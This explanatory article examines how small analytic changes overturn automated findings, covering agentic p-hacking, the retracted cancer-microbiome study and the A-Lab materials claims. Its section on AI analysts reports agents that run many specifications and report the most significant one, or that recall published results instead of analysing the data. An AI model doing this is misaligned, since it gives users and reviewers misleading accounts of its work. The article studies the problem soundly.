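# Brittleness of AI-derived results: how small changes in assumptions or data can overturn automated findings

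## What makes an automated finding brittle

An automated finding is a claim about the world, such as "A raises B", that a machine-learning system or an AI agent has drawn from data. The system may be a classifier trained on medical records, or a language model that writes and runs its own statistical analyses. The finding is brittle when a small, defensible change to the data, the analysis or an assumption reverses it or leaves it without support. Researchers test for brittleness by making such changes, called perturbations. A finding is robust if it survives the perturbations tried so far, though an untried one could still overturn it.

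A perturbation is defensible if a competent analyst could have made the same choice in the first place, for reasons unrelated to the answer. Throwing out half the data may break a finding, but that doesn't show the finding is brittle. The damage comes in degrees. If dropping one variable turns an effect from clearly positive to clearly negative, the claim is in serious trouble. If the effect stays positive but narrowly loses statistical significance, the evidence was thin to begin with, but the direction may still be right.

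A perturbation can enter an analysis at several points:

- Data processing: cleaning, filtering or rescaling the raw records in another way.
- A background assumption: replacing something the analysis takes for granted and never tests.
- The measuring instrument: swapping the device, software or language model that turns raw material into numbers.
- The specification: choosing other variables, another sample or another statistical model.
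- Selection after seeing results: taking into account the analyses that somebody ran and left out.
- A few observations: removing a handful of data points from a large set.
- A new dataset or model: repeating the work on fresh data, or with a different AI model doing it.

Concern about brittle findings predates language-model agents. Genevera Allen, a data scientist at Rice University, raised it at a news conference about clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups, according to a Science News report that Wiserpub reposted. Such an algorithm returns as many groups as it is told to find, whether three or four. Allen suggested perturbing and randomising the existing data to imitate future datasets, then checking whether the same groups of patients reappear.

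### Reproducibility, robustness, replicability

Researchers have used "reproducibility", "robustness" and "replicability" loosely for years. The Center for Open Science, which runs large projects on the credibility of research, concedes that some of its own "reproducibility projects" tested what most people call replicability. Its *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) gives each word one meaning. A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data produces it again, robust if it holds under justifiable alternative analyses of the same data, and replicable if it holds when the same question is tested on independent data.

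Suppose a researcher reports that a higher minimum wage lowered employment in one region. A colleague who runs the same code on the same data and gets the same number has reproduced the finding. If she then measures employment by hours worked instead of people in work, and it still falls, the finding is robust to that change. If someone else finds the same fall in another region's data, the finding has replicated.

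Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a result will pass the next. An analysis with a bug in its code can reproduce perfectly, because rerunning the code repeats the error. The Center for Open Science expected its SCORE programme, a large study of social and behavioural research, to show that successful reproduction does not by itself imply successful replication.

Reproducing a finding naturally comes before testing its robustness. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, test a finding's robustness only after an agent has reproduced it in full. They then change one choice and hold the rest fixed. Without a baseline that matches the published number, it would be unclear whether the new choice changed the result or the reconstruction was already wrong. This baseline is often missing. According to the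 University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*, which describes a study of 600 papers in *Nature* in April 2026, most results reproduce when authors provide data and code, but most papers still do not share them.

### Estimands, specifications and p-values

"The effect of the minimum wage on employment" is too vague to calculate. It could mean the average change in the share of teenagers in work, the share of adults in work, or weekly hours. The exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate is its estimand. Two analysts with different estimands can disagree without either having made a mistake. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, fixed the estimand before their agents began because one agent might otherwise report an odds ratio and another a risk difference, and the two numbers would seem to conflict.

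A specification is one complete set of choices for estimating the estimand: the sample, the variables, the statistical model and the test. For example, four ways to define the sample, five sets of control variables, three models and two treatments of missing data make 120 specifications, and a reasonable person could defend many of them.

Each specification usually produces a p-value. Even if the minimum wage had no effect, employment would differ somewhat between the places that raised it and the places that did not, because samples are noisy. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, assuming there is no effect and the analysis was fixed in advance. By convention, a result with a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant. A p-value of 0.03 means that, under those assumptions, a difference at least this large would occur 3% of the time, not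 that the finding has a 3% chance of being wrong.

That last condition is where most of the trouble starts. Take null data, which are data that somebody has simulated or shuffled so that the effect is absent. One valid test on null data gives a significant result 5% of the time and a non-significant one 95% of the time. Twenty independent tests all come out non-significant with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one significant result is therefore

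1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

An analyst who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise, each at the 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result. With 100 tests, the chance is above 99%. Real specifications share most of their data and many of their variables, so their results tend to move together and the true chance is usually lower. How much lower is hard to say, and a reader who sees only the one reported p-value cannot work it out.

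P-hacking is trying several specifications and reporting one because its result is significant. The reported p-value may be calculated correctly, but it is no longer the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis were true, because the calculation ignores how the result was selected.

Even an analyst who runs a single test and isn't hunting for significance can get a result that depends on a choice made after looking at the data. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this the "garden of forking paths" in 2013. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives a small example in which a mild preference for low p-values distorts the false-positive rate. An agent has two analyses available and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's own p-value. Even when p is 0.9, the agent still picks that analysis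 one time in ten. On null data, it picks the first analysis half the time overall. The probability that it does so and that p is also at or below 0.05 is 0.05 − 0.05²/2, or 0.04875. Dividing by one half gives a false-positive rate of 9.75% among the times the agent reports the first analysis, nearly twice the intended 5%.

One response is a multiverse analysis, which runs many defensible specifications, all 120 in the example, and reports the whole distribution of results. If the estimate is negative in nearly all of them, the one in the paper was not a lucky pick. If the estimates fall on both sides of zero, the published number mostly reflects the analyst's choices. Somebody still has to decide which specifications are reasonable, and can do so after seeing the results, which Bertran and colleagues list among the method's persistent problems. The 120 results are also not independent evidence,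 because they come from the same dataset and share its flaws.

### What an AI analyst does

An AI analyst is a language-model agent that chooses, codes and reports a data analysis by itself. The model only produces text, so separate software runs the commands in that text and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command.

In the experiments of Bertran and colleagues, each agent received a prompt containing a hypothesis, the location of a dataset and the estimand. It had a Python session, a command line and a file editor, and could use up to 250 messages or 60 minutes. The agent loaded and cleaned the data, dealt with missing values, chose control variables, fitted models, looked at the output and revised. It decided everything except the estimand and the format of the report. It then submitted code, a written report, a p-value and a verdict on whether the data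 supported the hypothesis.

Gunsilius and colleagues describe prompts ranging from a complete plan to a request to "find me something interesting". Everyday prompts are often much looser than a complete plan. They write the agent's choice of analysis as Q = A_r(D, Ξ), where r is the prompt, D the data and Ξ the randomness in the model's responses. The choice can therefore depend on the same data that the agent then uses for the test. It can also vary with Ξ, so the same prompt and data can lead to a different analysis on another run. Rerunning the agent's finished code is an easy way to check reproducibility, but rerunning the agent itself is closer to a check of robustness because it may choose another specification.

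In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asking for interesting patterns. Within minutes it had run all pairwise correlations and group comparisons. It reported the strongest significant result, which was that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. That p-value is less impressive given the number of comparisons. Even nine variables would make 36 pairs, and the smallest of 36 independent p-values on null data is 0.019 or lower about half the time. The agent did say that it had searched for patterns.

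Agents also search across models when the question is a plain yes or no. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) traces the vast majority of agents' strong "yes" answers on null data to at least one of two causes. Some agents misunderstood statistical significance, to the point of reading a high p-value as a strong result. Others tried multiple models and chose the most significant result.

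### Why cheap analysis makes it worse

People had these problems too, and teams of human analysts with the same data have often reached conflicting answers. But a person fitting models by hand gets tired, and each extra specification takes an afternoon. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent go through ten rounds of ten candidate models, able to see the earlier results, and then select one of the 100 as its final report. An analysis took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

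Agents therefore run more specifications, while people look at fewer. A researcher who runs 20 regressions has seen 20 results, and a co-author can ask about the 19 that weren't reported. When an agent runs 100, the other 99 are recorded only in a log, if anyone kept one. As Miao and colleagues point out, the selected analysis can have standard methods, sensible controls and code that runs, and still be unusual among the analyses the agent could have reported. A reviewer who checks only the final report can't see whether it is unusual in this way. Shin (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* that coding agents make specification search fast and cheap but also expand the range of analytic choices hidden from readers.

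Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents.

Agents have improved programming by trying things until they work, but *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) explains why this approach does not work for data analysis. Tests reject wrong versions of a program, so repeated attempts narrow the options. A data-analysis agent has no direct access to experiments, and nothing in the dataset rejects a wrong but statistically significant model, so further attempts only add candidates.

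Easier testing also weakens the traditional safeguard, the table of robustness checks at the back of a paper. Fishman and Sekeres argued in 2026 that a fixed set of checks provides less evidence when tests are easier to run, because an author who can search widely enough can look for a specification that passes them all. In their model, a journal that can commit to its rules in advance should require more evidence from authors who can search more. *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* takes this work further.

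### Brittle findings and false ones

A brittle finding may be true, and a robust one may be false.

A wrong result can be stable. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, a multiverse of 10,000 analyses that all use its readings will agree on the wrong temperature, and so will analyses of new data from the same thermometer. Agreement among AI analysts can mislead in a similar way. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled a published result from their training data instead of analysing the file. A hundred such agents would agree with the literature without providing new evidence for it.

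*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the analyst's freedom from pressures that lead elsewhere. An analyst who yields to such pressures tends to produce a brittle finding, because they have picked a favourable specification and similar ones give different results. An analyst who lacks ability may apply the same bad method every time, and then varying the specification within that method does not reveal the error. Only changing the instrument or the faulty assumption would reveal it.

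True effects can be too weak to pass every test. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. If a true effect is put through five independent tests, each with a respectable power of 80%, it will pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8^5). A rule that discards any finding that fails a single test would therefore discard about two-thirds of such effects.

Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, compared thirteen methods of judging whether a finding had replicated in new data. The estimated success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the method. They had expected effect sizes to shrink somewhat because their sample contained only positive results, which disproportionately come from studies where luck pushed the estimate up. A second measurement is unlikely to be as lucky, so its estimate tends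 to be smaller even when the effect is real.

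## Cancer types predicted from microbial DNA

A few microbes are known to cause cancer, such as human papillomavirus in the cervix and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) made the much broader claim that most major types of cancer carry their own mixture of microbes, and that a machine-learning model can recognise the cancer from traces of microbial DNA.

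The original study reused 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of DNA and RNA sequences from 33 types of cancer. Sequencing machines read DNA as millions of short fragments, called reads, and a tumour that contains bacteria yields some bacterial reads among the human ones. Most of the models that predicted cancer type from microbial reads were 95% to 100% accurate, according to *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023), the re-analysis that later overturned them. Some models worked on blood, even from patients with early-stage disease, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer.

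### From tumour sample to prediction

The pipeline had five steps:

1. Removing human reads. TCGA's files already recorded which reads matched a reference copy of the human genome. Poore and colleagues kept the ones that didn't.
2. Matching the rest to microbes. A program called Kraken looked for exact matches, at least 31 DNA letters long, between those reads and 59,974 microbial genomes. This gave a table of read counts for 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in each sample.
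3. Decontamination. Laboratory chemicals and equipment carry microbes of their own, so the team removed likely contaminants. The strictest version discarded up to 92.3% of the data.
4. Normalization. Hospitals and sequencing centres leave their own marks on the counts, known as batch effects. A tool called Voom put the counts on a logarithmic scale, and a second tool, supervised normalization (SNM), estimated the batch effects and subtracted them.
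5. Classification. For each cancer type, a model learned to tell its samples from all the others.

A model for a rare cancer can have high accuracy without detecting any cases. Only 79 of the samples came from adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, so a model that labels every sample negative is right 99.6% of the time. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, found that after the strictest decontamination only five of the 33 models did significantly better than a model with no information. One of the five was the adrenal model, which detected 96% of the adrenal cancers, and 71% of its positive predictions were correct.

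The most important microbe in one model was Hepandensovirus, which infects crustaceans. The top genus for bladder cancer came from seaweed, and the one for prostate cancer from hydrothermal vents. Some results were plausible. The liver cancer model relied most on the genus that includes hepatitis B virus, a known cause of liver cancer. The implausible microbes didn't refute the classifiers, but they led critics to re-examine the raw data.

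### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Matching reads to a human reference genome misses some human DNA, because older references had gaps and tumour DNA carries mutations. Gihawi and colleagues compared the reads left unmatched in three cancer types with a newer, complete human genome and found that between 14.5% and 51% of them were human, an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million reads per sample.

Kraken then compared those reads with a database that contained no human genome but many draft bacterial genomes. Such drafts often include stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Kraken counted any human read that matched one of these stretches as bacterial.

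The critics removed the extra human reads and recounted, using a database with finished bacterial genomes and the human genome. These are the averages for the three most abundant genera in 156 bladder samples:

| Genus | Reads per sample, original | Reads per sample, recount |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

Among genera with at least ten reads in the original table, 98.5% of the counts for bladder cancer, 92.9% for head and neck cancer, and 97.9% for breast cancer were at least ten times too high.

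This recount changed both the human filter and the database, so it can't separate their effects. A smaller experiment on one bladder tumour comes closer to separating them. Gihawi and colleagues took the reads left after filtering with the older human reference, as the original study had, and matched them against every *Streptococcus* genome available in 2016. They got 1,434,287 matches, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. After they added the human genome to the database and changed nothing else, 10,792 matches remained.

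Inaccurate microbial counts undermine any claim about which microbes live in a tumour, but they don't explain why the classifiers were so accurate. To produce that accuracy, misread human DNA would have to differ consistently between the 33 cancers. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, a 2023 blog post with its own simulations, describes this as unlikely to account for all of the signal. The critics found a better explanation in the normalisation step.

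### A virus with no reads

In the raw table, 17,624 of 17,625 samples had no Hepandensovirus reads and the other had two, so a model cannot learn anything about adrenal cancer from those counts.

Voom turns these zeros into other numbers. Zero has no logarithm, so in its standard form Voom adds a half to each count and scales by the total reads counted in the sample:

value = log₂((count + 0.5) / (total + 1) × 1,000,000).

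A zero therefore becomes about −1 in a sample with a million counted reads and about 2.3 in a sample with 100,000. The virus is absent from both, but the values depend on how much sequencing each sample received. SNM then shifted the values again to correct for centre and hospital.

In the final data, 71 of the 79 adrenal samples had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 samples of other kinds had a value that low or lower. A one-line rule that labels any sample at or below this value as adrenal therefore finds 90% of the adrenal cancers and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. Poore and colleagues replied that the adrenal samples differed from the others by only 0.006, which they considered insignificant. But Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer pointed out that the algorithm can place a threshold inside even a tiny gap.

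### How empty data can produce a perfect classifier

An invented example shows how this can happen. A virus is absent from all of 100 tumours, 50 of type A and 50 of type B. Centre 1 sequenced 40 A and 10 B tumours, and centre 2 sequenced 10 A and 40 B. Centre 1 counts 125,000 reads per sample and centre 2 counts 62,500, so Voom's formula turns each zero count into 2 for centre 1 and 3 for centre 2.

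Now normalize. Subtracting each centre's average removes the batch effect and leaves every tumour at 0. That could also erase real differences between the cancers, so this simple method protects them by adding back the average for each cancer type:

- Type A: (40 × 2 + 10 × 3) / 50 = 2.2
- Type B: (10 × 2 + 40 × 3) / 50 = 2.8

Every A tumour now has the value 2.2 and every B tumour 2.8. The rule "above 2.5 means B" classifies all 100 tumours correctly, using values for a virus that none of them has. Before normalization, the best rule classified 80 correctly by using the value to identify the centre. If each centre had sequenced 25 tumours of each type, both averages would have been 2.5 and the rule could not have distinguished the types.

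SNM uses more elaborate arithmetic but has the same weakness. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023) simulated 200 samples with batch effects and no disease signal. When a fake disease label was assigned at random, SNM removed the batch effects and added no obvious pattern. But when the label was more common in some batches than others, the normalized samples grouped by fake disease.

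The usual safeguard is cross-validation, in which researchers split the samples into, say, ten groups, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been tested. In the example, this gives 100% accuracy. The test tumours were never used for training, but their values of 2.2 and 2.8 were calculated using their own labels before the data were split. This is data leakage, in which processing the inputs gives the model information about the answer.

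If the analyst splits the data into training and test sets before normalizing and hides the test labels, the normalization cannot use those labels to select which average to add back. Every test tumour then gets the same value, and the classifier is right half the time. A doctor with a new patient also lacks the label, because the test is supposed to identify the cancer type. Splitting first would still not reveal the weaker leak through the sequencing centre, because the test tumours come from the same two centres. Detecting that leak requires tumours from other centres.

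Gihawi and colleagues ran a similar test on the real data. From the raw table they took a block of 16,567 samples and 170 genera in which every count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the normalized values, which existed for 66 of those genera, and ran the original classification code on the 12,803 primary tumours. The median model correctly identified 94% of the samples of its target cancer and rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 models matched or outperformed the published ones. Since the raw rows were identical, all of that performance came from the normalization. They did not establish exactly where the normalization had gone wrong.

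### The original authors' defence

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) replied for the original team in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. Their most direct point is that they did not give the cancer type to the normalization method, SNM. They asked it to protect the sample type (primary tumour, blood or normal tissue). The blog post had assumed that SNM was given the cancer type, and its author corrected it.

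So the invented example is not exactly what happened. But the reply is weaker than it looks for the models that separate tumours from normal tissue, because sample type is what those models predict. None of the 906 head and neck samples contained a read from the virus Mulikevirus, yet after normalization most normal samples had lower values for it than the tumours did. Sepich-Poore and colleagues concede that information about cancer type could in theory have leaked in through the sequencing centre and hospital, because neither handled an even mix of cancers.

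They argue that any such leak made little practical difference. They trained models separately within seven sequencing centres, once on raw counts and once on normalized ones, and the two sets performed equally well and relied on similar microbes. This is good evidence that the raw counts differ between cancers, but weaker evidence about the published models, which learned from all the centres together. When all the samples come from one centre, the centre can't reveal the cancer type, so the comparison removes one route the leak could have taken. They also tested models on shuffled labels, but this check misses the leak if the shuffling happens after normalization, because the shuffled labels no longer match whatever information normalization added to the data. Neither check explains how an empty table produced accurate classifiers.

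They found human sequence in just 583 of the 59,963 genomes they checked in their database, about 1%. After they removed all 145 affected genera, the models performed about as well as before. They blamed the gap in read counts mainly on the critics' use of the complete human genome as a filter, which didn't exist in 2020. With the critics' own database, switching to that filter cut the microbial counts about 25-fold on average.

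The team may be right about the classifiers, and it couldn't have used a reference that hadn't been published. But even a small share of contaminated genomes can produce many miscounted reads, because a great many reads can match one short stretch of human sequence. Whether the filter or the database was more to blame makes no difference to the original counts. The team's own later work had already cut the microbial share of TCGA reads from 2.5% to 0.08%.

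The strongest part of the defence is a new analysis, in which Sepich-Poore and colleagues filtered the reads against several human genomes, cleaned the microbial database and kept 689 species with good coverage. A model then predicted which of 24 cancer types each tumour was. Its accuracy was 79%, averaged over the types so that common cancers didn't dominate, whereas always guessing the most common cancer would be right 8% of the time. Models trained on raw counts within single centres also beat chance. The team got a similar result from the earlier data using only 184 genera that a separate study had found in tumours after extensive contamination controls.

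The data do differ between cancer types, but the cancers themselves may not cause the differences. A stomach tumour may contain different bacteria from a brain tumour because the two organs differ in the bacteria they contain. Comparing a tumour with normal tissue from the same organ is a more demanding test. The new analysis could tell the two apart for liver and stomach cancer, but not for lung adenocarcinoma or the most common kidney cancer. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* used normal tissue to correct a subset of the original counts, and the samples then stopped grouping by cancer type. The same correction had less effect on the critics' cleaned counts. It could also have removed a real signal if bacteria from a tumour had spread into the normal tissue next to it.

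### Retractions and a recount

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. The editors wrote that expert reviewers had confirmed that "some of the findings" were affected and that the corresponding conclusions no longer had support. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, reported that by then other papers had cited it 610 times and it had helped to launch a company, Micronoma. Rob Knight, who led the study, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

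More than a dozen other studies had downloaded the data. One, published in *Nature Communications* in 2022, used the normalized table to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. The researchers later re-analysed their data with an updated pipeline, could not reproduce the original results, and withdrew the paper, as Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) explain in *Retraction Note*. Their original code might well have reproduced the published numbers from the same table, but the finding was brittle because it failed when the processing changed. The journal *iMeta* attached an *EXPRESSION OF CONCERN* (2024) to a study of microbes in adrenal cancer, and that study's researchers agreed to re-analyse their data.

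In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University, led by Yuchen Ge and Steven Salzberg, published a much larger recount. Both had worked on the 2023 critique, so the recount isn't an independent check on it. The team searched 5,734 TCGA samples from 25 cancer types after filtering against two human genomes and removing likely contaminants. ecancer reports that the retracted study had counted 56 times as many microbial reads half of the time, and 9,000 times as many 5% of the time. Even after this filtering, the team still found papillomavirus in cervical and some head and neck cancers, and *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer. Salzberg said they found no association with a microbiome for many other cancers.

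Even these stricter counts give some support to the idea of cancer-specific microbes. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* compares them with the original team's newer data, recording only which microbes were present in each cancer. For 19 or 20 of 24 cancer types, depending on the direction of the comparison, a cancer's profile in one dataset most closely matched the same cancer's profile in the other. The paper treats this as evidence of biology rather than a processing artefact. The match makes an artefact of one particular pipeline less likely, but both datasets come from TCGA, so a contaminant from a hospital that mostly supplied one kind of tumour could appear in both. Distinguishing such contamination from biology would require new tumours, with each cancer type spread evenly across hospitals and laboratories.

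## New materials claimed by an autonomous laboratory

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders with almost no human help. Machine-learning programs choose the recipes, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and other programs analyse the product and decide what to try next. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, 2023) that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

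The claim was that the laboratory had made the materials and that they were new. The first part has mostly held up, but the second depended on an assumption about how atoms are arranged in a crystal, and it failed when other chemists dropped that assumption.

### Targets and recipes

*Nature* has since published a corrected version of the paper under a new title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, which describes the method. The targets came from the Materials Project, an online database of crystal structures, many of which exist only as calculations. Each entry has an energy computed with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation in quantum mechanics. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The team kept compounds that were stable or within 0.01 electronvolts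 per atom of stability, and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

To find new compounds, the team kept only entries that the Materials Project marked "theoretical", meaning they were absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large collection of experimentally determined structures. The team then removed any composition listed in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes text-mined from more than 24,000 publications, which left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 would be stable in air, and the team chose targets from those based on how easy the ingredients were to get.

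For each target, a model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes by analogy with similar compounds. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground the result and put it in an X-ray machine. If no sample contained more than 50% of the target compound, a second program planned further attempts from the reactions seen so far. The first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, stalled at two intermediate compounds that had almost no energy left to release by reacting further. The program found a route through a different intermediate, and the paper's supplement gives the final yield as 75%.

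### Identifying the powder

A crucible may come out of the furnace holding the target, unreacted ingredients, some other compound or a mixture. The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to tell them apart. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at angles where the reflections from successive layers reinforce each other. For layers a distance d apart and X-rays of wavelength λ, the condition is

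λ = 2d sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A scan across many angles gives a row of peaks. Their positions depend on the spacings in the crystal, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where.

A neural network compared each scan with simulated patterns of known compounds and of the target. The target had no measured pattern, so the team simulated one from its computed structure. They first corrected the structure's volume, because DFT overestimates volumes by about 4% on average.

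The next step was Rietveld refinement. The analyst proposes a list of compounds, software calculates the pattern they would produce together, and the analyst adjusts their dimensions and proportions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. This usually takes an experienced crystallographer. The A-Lab used a program trained by reinforcement learning to reduce the mismatch. According to the supplement, it was trained on eight scans of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested on three mixtures of two other simple compounds. That is little preparation for messy samples of complicated phosphates. The program was also rewarded only for how well the proposed compounds fitted, not for checking whether different compounds would fit just as well.

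### Atoms that share a site

A crystal repeats the same arrangement of sites. In an ordered crystal, each type of site holds one element, while in a crystal with compositional disorder, two or more elements share a type of site more or less at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed salt. Compositional disorder is very common.

Density functional theory (DFT) calculations need a whole atom at every site, so they can't easily handle a site that is 75% magnesium and 25% nickel. The Materials Project therefore represents every compound as ordered. A regular arrangement of magnesium and nickel gets its own entry, marked "theoretical" if nobody has made it, even when the disordered version has been in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) for decades. The A-Lab's filter could let such entries through as new materials.

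Allowing for disorder changes the diffraction pattern expected from Mg₃NiO₄, a compound that the autonomous run failed to make and the team got afterwards by regrinding and reheating the sample by hand. In the predicted crystal, nickel sits at the corners of each cube and magnesium at the centre of each face. The metal atoms therefore lie in alternating layers, one with equal amounts of nickel and magnesium and the next with magnesium only. Because the layers differ, the pattern should include an extra peak near 21°. If magnesium and nickel share their sites at random, every layer is the same on average, so the reflections from neighbouring layers cancel and this peak is absent.

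The measured pattern has no peak there, as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, pointed out. It looks like a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years as a catalyst. The size of the cube supports this. Its edge is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide, and in a random mixture it should shrink in proportion to the share of nickel. With nickel at a quarter of the metal sites, the edge should be

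4.214 − 0.25 × (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 4.203 ångströms.

The structure file published with the A-Lab paper gives a lattice parameter of 4.20311 Å, and in that file magnesium and nickel already share their sites. The team had made a powder with the right composition, but it wasn't a new material.

### The re-analysis

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the paper on X soon after it appeared. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then proposed a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). Their group, with Leeman as first author, examined 43 compounds: the 41 in the headline claim and two that the original team had made with human help.

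The group reconstructed each measured pattern from the graphs in the paper's supplement by adding the plotted fit to the plotted mismatch. They acknowledged that this gave them poorer data than the originals. They refitted only some of the patterns, using the same software as the A-Lab, and for the 18 phosphates they mostly made preliminary matches to known compounds.

The lab had classed 36 of the 43 samples as full successes, meaning that more than half the powder was the target. Leeman and colleagues counted these problems among them:

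| Problem | Samples (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Fit too poor to identify the product | 18 |
| Structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

Many samples had more than one problem. The only sample without any was CaFe₂P₂O₉, which had appeared in the literature before the A-Lab paper came out. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the lab had discovered nothing new and had made at most three of its predicted compounds, all already published. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the automated refinement was at "completely novice human level".

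The critics rely on the rule of thumb that there is no need to propose a new compound if known ones explain a pattern. The rule works well for Mg₃NiO₄, where an expected peak is missing. It is less decisive for MgTi₂NiO₆, whose ordered and disordered versions have peaks at the same angles and nearly the same heights. The known disordered version, plus a little nickel oxide, fits that scan adequately, but the ordered one might too. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would settle the matter is at 9.3°, just below the 10° where the A-Lab's scans started. For compounds like these, the critics showed that the evidence for a new material was missing, which is enough to make the finding brittle but leaves open whether the ordered crystal was there.

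A later database search supports the main point. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for known disordered compounds from which a given ordered structure could derive. Of 35 compounds that the A-Lab had reported making, 22 had a known disordered parent. The program found parents for 21 of these, including three that Leeman and colleagues had not matched to an ICSD entry. Leeman and colleagues had found the remaining parent by hand. The search shows that most of the targets were closely related to known materials, though it can't identify what the A-Lab actually made.

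### The authors' reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that "it was our objective to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". According to Leeman and colleagues, the team also said that the materials were new to the A-Lab. The critics answered that if "novel" meant only that, the phrase "novel materials" in the title and abstract would mislead readers.

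The formal correction came in 2026, more than two years after publication. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, say that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The new title replaces "novel materials" with "inorganic materials". The corrected text adds up as follows:

- The original count was 41 compounds from 58 targets.
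- The team removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which it had included in the training data by mistake. That left 40 from 57.
- The team re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40.
- The other four were inconclusive, because known compounds could produce similar patterns.

The success rate is therefore 36 of 57, or 63%, down from 71%. By coincidence, the critics' table also covers 36 samples, but it includes the two made with human help and leaves out seven in which the target was less than half the powder. Reviewers assessed the new X-ray analysis before *Nature* published the correction.

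The corrected paper also states that, because the databases can represent only ordered structures, the team counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. This removes much of the apparent conflict with the critics. For example, Szymanski and colleagues can correctly count a powder in which magnesium and nickel share sites as a success even if Leeman and colleagues are also right that it is a known compound.

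The definition is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a powder with a given composition and basic structure. It doesn't help establish whether the material is new, because in many of these targets only the atomic order distinguished the predicted material from a known one. That order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

Some of the disagreement is about what the samples contain, not about definitions. The critics refitted the sample that the lab had identified as Ba₂ZrSnO₆ and found 44% barium tin oxide, 21% of a known compound in which tin and zirconium share sites, and unreacted ingredients. By those figures, the sample would fall short of the lab's 50% threshold even if the disordered compound counted as the target. In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues say that the pattern in each of the 36 confirmed cases can't be fitted satisfactorily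 without the target, though they concede that many samples contain prominent by-products. They had the original data, while the critics worked from traced graphs, which is a reason to give the new analysis more weight. But they were assessing their own work, and outside chemists have not remade the samples.

### What the correction left standing

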